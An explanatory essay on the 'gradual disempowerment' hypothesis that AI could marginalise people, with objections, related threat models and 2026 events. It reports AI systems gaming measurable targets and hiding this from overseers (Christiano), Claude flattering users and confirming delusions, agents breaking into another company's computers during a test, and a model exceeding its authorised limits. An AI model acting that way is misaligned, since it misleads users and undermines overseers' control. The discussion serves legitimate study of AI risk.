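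A separate disagreement concerns a future in which people survive but have nothing they need to do. Bostrom is cautiously optimistic in *Deep Utopia*. He thinks people could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences, do things for their own sake, set themselves artificial goals as players do in a game, and take part in relationships and traditions. Mountaineers, for example, already climb peaks that a helicopter could reach. Some tasks also lose their point when delegated, such as a father going to the school play because his child wants him there.

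Grey and Segerie use the term "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living, for the possibility that people will be safe and comfortable but lack purpose because machines do everything meaningful better. People could invent artificial challenges, but might find them unsatisfying because nothing depends on them. A mountaineer who could call a helicopter may still feel that her climb matters, but it is less clear that a scientist would spend ten years looking for a cure that a machine could find in a few hours.

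Evidence about life without work is mixed. After the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that people did less in their free time once it was unlimited. Library loans fell by about half, even though borrowing had become free. But the villagers were also very poor. Many pensioners with a decent income enjoy not working, but they have usually had a career and often have grandchildren or neighbours who depend on them. Neither group shows how people would feel if nobody had ever needed them.

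The scientist looking for a cure may be the clearest test of these opinions. If a machine found the cure first, she would lose the purpose of her working life. Yet it would be deeply wrong of her to wish the machine had failed, because her patients would die without the cure. Obsolescence can therefore be a loss to the people who experience it and still be worth accepting because it benefits others.

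That judgement assumes the patients receive the cure. Bostrom's utopia similarly assumes that people who contribute nothing to the economy still get a generous share of its output. The English landowners who did no work kept their rents partly because they also made the laws. People who lived on the income from machines would need comparable power over the state.

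## Scenarios in which humans are gradually marginalised

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that nearly everybody could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. English landowners lost power in a similar way during the Industrial Revolution, when entrepreneurs overtook them even though the landowners had started far ahead. The AI researcher Beren Millidge takes this as a warning that owning capital may not protect anyone's power while technology changes fast.

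*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the case in six claims. It calls economies and governments, as well as AI systems, "aligned" to the degree that they give people what they want.

1. The large systems that shape people's lives, such as the economy and the state, are fairly well aligned, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
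3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of steering weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the others.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

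These claims could all hold even if no AI system sought power and every company, ministry and household handed work over to AI for sensible reasons of its own.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Explicit steering is easy to recognise, as when voters remove a government, shoppers boycott a brand or workers go on strike. Implicit steering happens without anyone intending it. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. A dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Cafés serve the coffee people like because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work.

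The argument rests mostly on implicit steering, because explicit steering often depends on it. For example, a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the shoppers have money to withhold. Implicit steering also restrains governments that hold no elections. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate it because no society has ever been without it.

Nobody has seen what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens. The closest cases are rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that a government listens less to citizens it does not need. Political scientists disagree about this. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), followed countries over many decades and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic.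 Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, but it is only a partial test because it still needs Norwegians as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

Pensioners are another partial test of whether societies will look after people whose labour they don't need. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners although few of them work. Pensioners can vote, and younger workers support their pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Deliberate political choices can therefore protect people who don't work, at least while the economy still needs other people's labour.

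### Economy, culture and state

In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour. People thus make most things for other people. Competition could change this if companies that supervise their AI systems closely fall behind companies that don't. The change may begin before jobs are automated, since neither students nor employers want to pay for years of training in a job they expect a machine to do soon. If wages then shrink, as some of the economic models described earlier predict, households lose most of their influence over what the economy produces.

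Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

People who lose influence over the economy can also become unable to afford what they once could, even if their incomes grow. In an example with invented numbers, people initially direct 95% of all spending and AI systems direct 5%. Human income grows by 2% a year and the AI systems' spending by 20%. After 40 years, human income is 2.2 times its original level, but people direct less than 3% of spending, and the whole economy is almost 76 times its original size. If the price of land has risen as much as the economy has grown, a family that once spent a tenth of its income on land would need more than three times its entire income for the same plot. If the price had risen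 no faster than the family's income, the family would have lost only influence.

The argument about culture draws on the study of cultural evolution. Ideas have always needed living people to carry them, which limits how harmful they can be. A sect that forbids its members to have children, for example, usually stays small. If AI systems can produce, spread and respond to ideas, an ideology could thrive without benefiting people, or even while calling for their extinction.

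Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Machines helped preserve the character, but it first spread because people found it fascinating.

States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as police and soldiers, and run the legal system day to day. AI companies could replace workers as the main source of tax revenue. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace police and soldiers who might disobey, and could stop a protest before it grew. AI systems could also draft and interpret laws. Each change would appeal to a government, especially one that fears a rival country will make it first.

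| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer but direct a shrinking share of resources | People cannot afford land, energy or other necessities |
| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins, much as Indigenous cultures do within modern North American states | Culture no longer benefits people and may manipulate them |
| State | Elections continue, but AI systems shape and carry out most decisions | The state treats its citizens as a nuisance or a threat |

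The three systems can keep one another in check, as when a government regulates an industry, but their influence on one another can also do harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. An industry that profits from replacing people could do the same on a larger scale.

### Needed or merely informed

All three parts of the argument involve a loss of understanding. Markets may become too fast and complex for people to follow. Culture may produce artefacts and meanings that people cannot understand. Laws may become so intricate that citizens need an AI system to tell them what they are allowed to do. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

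Cattle lack both understanding and influence, but an animal can have one without the other. A cow that understood the meat trade would still be in the barn. A carthorse in 1900 understood nothing about the economy, yet its owner fed it because he needed its labour. For animals, at least, being needed is better protection than being informed, though it did not protect the horse from hard work.

The argument would largely hold even if people understood everything but were no longer needed, because its second, third and fifth claims don't depend on ignorance. Workers a company no longer needs cannot threaten it with a strike, even if they know why they aren't needed. A government may know that automating its army weakens its citizens and do it anyway because a neighbouring country is doing the same.

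People can organise, vote and write constitutions while they still have the power to do so, and they are more likely to act in time if they understand where a trend leads. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest requiring AI outputs in areas such as law and science to be easy for people to understand. Such a rule would help people use the influence they already have, but it would not give them more.

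### Two related accounts

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this scenario in "What failure looks like" (2019). Machine learning works by trial and error, so it works best when people can measure success. Christiano expected it to make people much better at getting what they can measure, but only slightly better at getting what they want.

A police force may want less crime but measure only reported crime. An AI system told to reduce reported burglaries might recommend better locks, or it might make the reporting form so tedious that victims give up. Either would lower the figure. People can correct the second method once they notice it, but Christiano feared that AI systems would also become better at keeping them from noticing. Companies would report profits and voters would feel well informed while both lost touch with what was happening. He called this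 a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

Understanding matters more in Christiano's version, because people go wrong by trusting measurements that no longer track what they care about. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if the measurements were perfectly accurate. Christiano also described a second stage, in which AI systems that seek influence come to dominate and then cause a sudden breakdown. Gradual disempowerment can happen without this stage.

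In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, with "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms slowly weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

Her scenario is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda and fake recordings have ruined public debate. Criminals can attack power grids through insecure household devices. Governments watch their citizens closely. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of all wealth. Then a cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that nobody trusts can neither calm their citizens nor cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

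Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. The pandemic shows that a local problem can spread around the world within weeks, but it is poor evidence for a permanent collapse because the world recovered.

The two gradual accounts would call for different warning signs. Kasirzadeh describes institutions that become more fragile and eventually fail, while Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may work better than ever by the usual measures, with rising output and falling crime, even as people matter less and less to them.

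### Would owners and rulers lose power too?

The most detailed objections are in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which the AI researcher Tom Davidson offers as rough notes. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that somebody would still own the machines. If AI systems are paid nothing, all income goes to the owners. If they are paid, competition between systems that anyone can copy should push their wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Owners could have AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax whatever the machines did earn.

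Davidson finds it even harder to see how the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies would lose control. There are few of them, they have strong reasons to keep their power, and they would have truthful, superhuman AI advisers to warn them. If competition were leading them all to disaster, they could agree to stop. This argument assumes that their AI systems are aligned. If they were not, he thinks the danger would mostly be the familiar risk of AI seeking power.

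In the discussion that followed, Kulveit replied that formal power can outlive real power. Britain's tax office, for example, still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it, as his predecessors did. Another participant objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. On this reading, the monarchy's loss of power looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual drift.

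Kulveit's better argument is a dilemma about whom a government's AI systems would serve. If they serve the state as an institution, ministers may end up approving decisions they have no real power to change. If they serve the president personally, the country is heading towards dictatorship. Davidson asks why the ministers in the first case would not foresee this and change the systems' goals. They might, but ordinary citizens lose influence in either case.

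Davidson largely accepts that last point. He agrees that a state may neglect citizens whose work it does not need, and that power could become concentrated among a few owners, executives and officials. The disagreement is mainly about whether those few would eventually lose power too. The answer matters a great deal for the long-term future, but everyone else would be marginalised either way.

Davidson and Kulveit disagree more deeply about culture. Davidson expects audiences to keep culture in check, because people harmed by AI-made content will visibly do badly and others will copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit answers that this assumes people's wishes are fixed, when culture largely shapes them. He points to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence political debate in the United States, although their owners have almost no economic power. Davidson replies that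 people would own the AI systems that make culture, but a company can own such a system and still let it produce whatever attracts the most attention.

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the hypothesis himself. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and the AI systems are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Users get ahead by tolerating the misalignment, and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Those who object use less AI and fall behind. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use systems that divert more than 99% of the value they produce to their own aims. Davidson found the story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

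### Shifting the burden

Several of these defences rely on one institution to make up for the failure of another. For example, if wages disappear, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this shifts the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens would then depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes, which would give it power over them. Similarly, giving the state power to protect people from harmful AI-made culture would let it decide what they may hear.

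Davidson suggests limiting this dependence by having the state give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not need a new political decision every year. He also asks why the state would matter more than it does today, since wages and property already depend on its laws.

A defender of the hypothesis answered him with the example of a theft. A worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. People who lived entirely on investments would be in the pensioner's position, because even if the state didn't have to pay them, they would depend on it to continue respecting their property. They would therefore be less secure than people who can also work. The state would not necessarily take their property, and a country with strong courts might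 never do so.

Kulveit and colleagues have little confidence in the remedies they consider, which include limits on what AI systems may own or decide, taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic procedures, and AI "delegates" that would argue for each person's interests. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind others. They also say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the gradual marginalisation of humans.

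### Would people fight back?

The sociological objection is that people would resist being marginalised. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out negative feedback, which would slow or reverse the trend. They treat people as onlookers, although new technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

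Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government controls companies and public debate more tightly. Within a country, people whose livelihoods depend on AI might form one political bloc, and people displaced by AI might form another. He cites early signs of resistance, including hunger strikes, attempts to spoil training data, and the rules on AI that American screenwriters demanded during their 2023 strike.

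The criticism is partly unfair. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, citizens resist surveillance and riot when the power fails, but their resistance makes governments more repressive and the collapse worse. She also allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution but argue that an automated security force could suppress them. Neither account describes resistance that succeeds.

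Resistance to automation has sometimes worked. Power looms spread despite the Luddites, but Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on their old scale after the Swing Riots. Screenwriters also won limits on how studios could use AI. But the studios still needed writers, and the government that put down the Swing Riots needed soldiers. If the influence people have because institutions need them matters as much as Kulveit and colleagues think, resistance works best early and becomes less effective as people gain more reason to resist.

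Jedlička concedes that events might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them. His criticism is therefore a good reason to doubt that marginalisation would be smooth and worldwide, but a weaker reason to expect that people would stop it while they still could.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this marginalisation would begin. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, since owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge and a growing number of jobs to consist of controlling AI systems. Companies would have a commercial reason to keep this control.

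Slow change is compatible with a hypothesis about gradual change. It would give people more time to respond, but that helps only if they use it. The main disagreement is over the claim about jobs, because people would still be needed if they supervised AI. The evidence from software is not encouraging. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a shrinking share of code changes as AI wrote more of them, although they still reviewed most. Programming may be unusual, though, because hospitals and courts cannot reorganise as quickly as software teams.

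### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

No study has measured whether people are losing influence over society because of AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the closest large study, looks at individuals. It examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

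Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Losing a skill is not disempowerment by itself. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered. Someone who opposes clearing a forest but submits an AI-written public comment that misstates her view has been disempowered, even though she could have written a better one herself.

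A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm and used a Claude model to rate its severity. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user let Claude make most of her decisions. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users expressing regret, typically with remarks like "it wasn't me", after sending messages that Claude had written.

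| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs of actions that did not fit the person's values | 0.018% |
| Signs of inauthentic value judgements | None found |

Severe cases were rare (about 0.076% of conversations), but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. The AI most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought, rather than by inventing something false.

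The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. The ratings are also imprecise. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a rating of "moderate" where a person would have said "severe" counted as close.

Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users chose to rate. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the kind of people who send ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, and most people whose beliefs had become distorted kept those beliefs. This counts against Davidson's hope that people will recognise harmful AI content and turn away from it. But his argument is about what people learn from one another over years,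 and a thumbs-up records only a first reaction.

These conversations fall far short of a loss of human influence over society, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible connection. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people who work without AI. If the teams win because they are faster, and their work reflects the AI's judgements more than their human members' values, the economy could drift away from those values even while everyone still has a job. The study doesn't test this, and its workplace-related results offer little support, since software was the largest category and had one of the lowest rates.

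### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development. The events of 2026 are a first chance to see whether anything like this is happening.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. NDTV reported that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans. OpenAI paused some of its training and, according to Reuters, shelved the release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

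These are examples of negative feedback, because companies gave up something they wanted. They also support Davidson's view that the leaders of AI companies would notice a danger and talk to one another about it. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The companies' steps are mostly voluntary, so a company that fears losing its lead can abandon them.

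The calls are weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, because they responded mainly to the danger of AI systems escaping human control. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers during a test. An incident like this has a date, a victim and a culprit, which is not the case when a ministry automates one more office or a company hires no juniors for another year. People could become very good at stopping such escapes and still hand over the economy to systems that do exactly what their owners ask.

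The mathematicians who signed the Leiden Declaration in June came closer to the kind of resistance that would matter here, because they defended human judgement in their own field before any disaster had occurred. Stronger evidence would be a country or an industry that kept people in important roles, to its own visible disadvantage, even after its rivals had automated those roles.

### Personal estimates

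The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that he saw a 50% chance of people gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI and going extinct as a result, in addition to the risk from more sudden disasters. He placed most of this chance between 2030 and 2040. He imagined industries automating one after another until they could sustain an economy without people, who would then die from pollution, a lack of resources or war.

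Davidson guesses that a future in which AI is aligned but all people still lose power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. His figure includes futures in which people survive, while Critch's covers only extinction and does not assume that AI is aligned, so the two are not directly comparable. Both are personal judgements, and there is no record of similar events to check them against.
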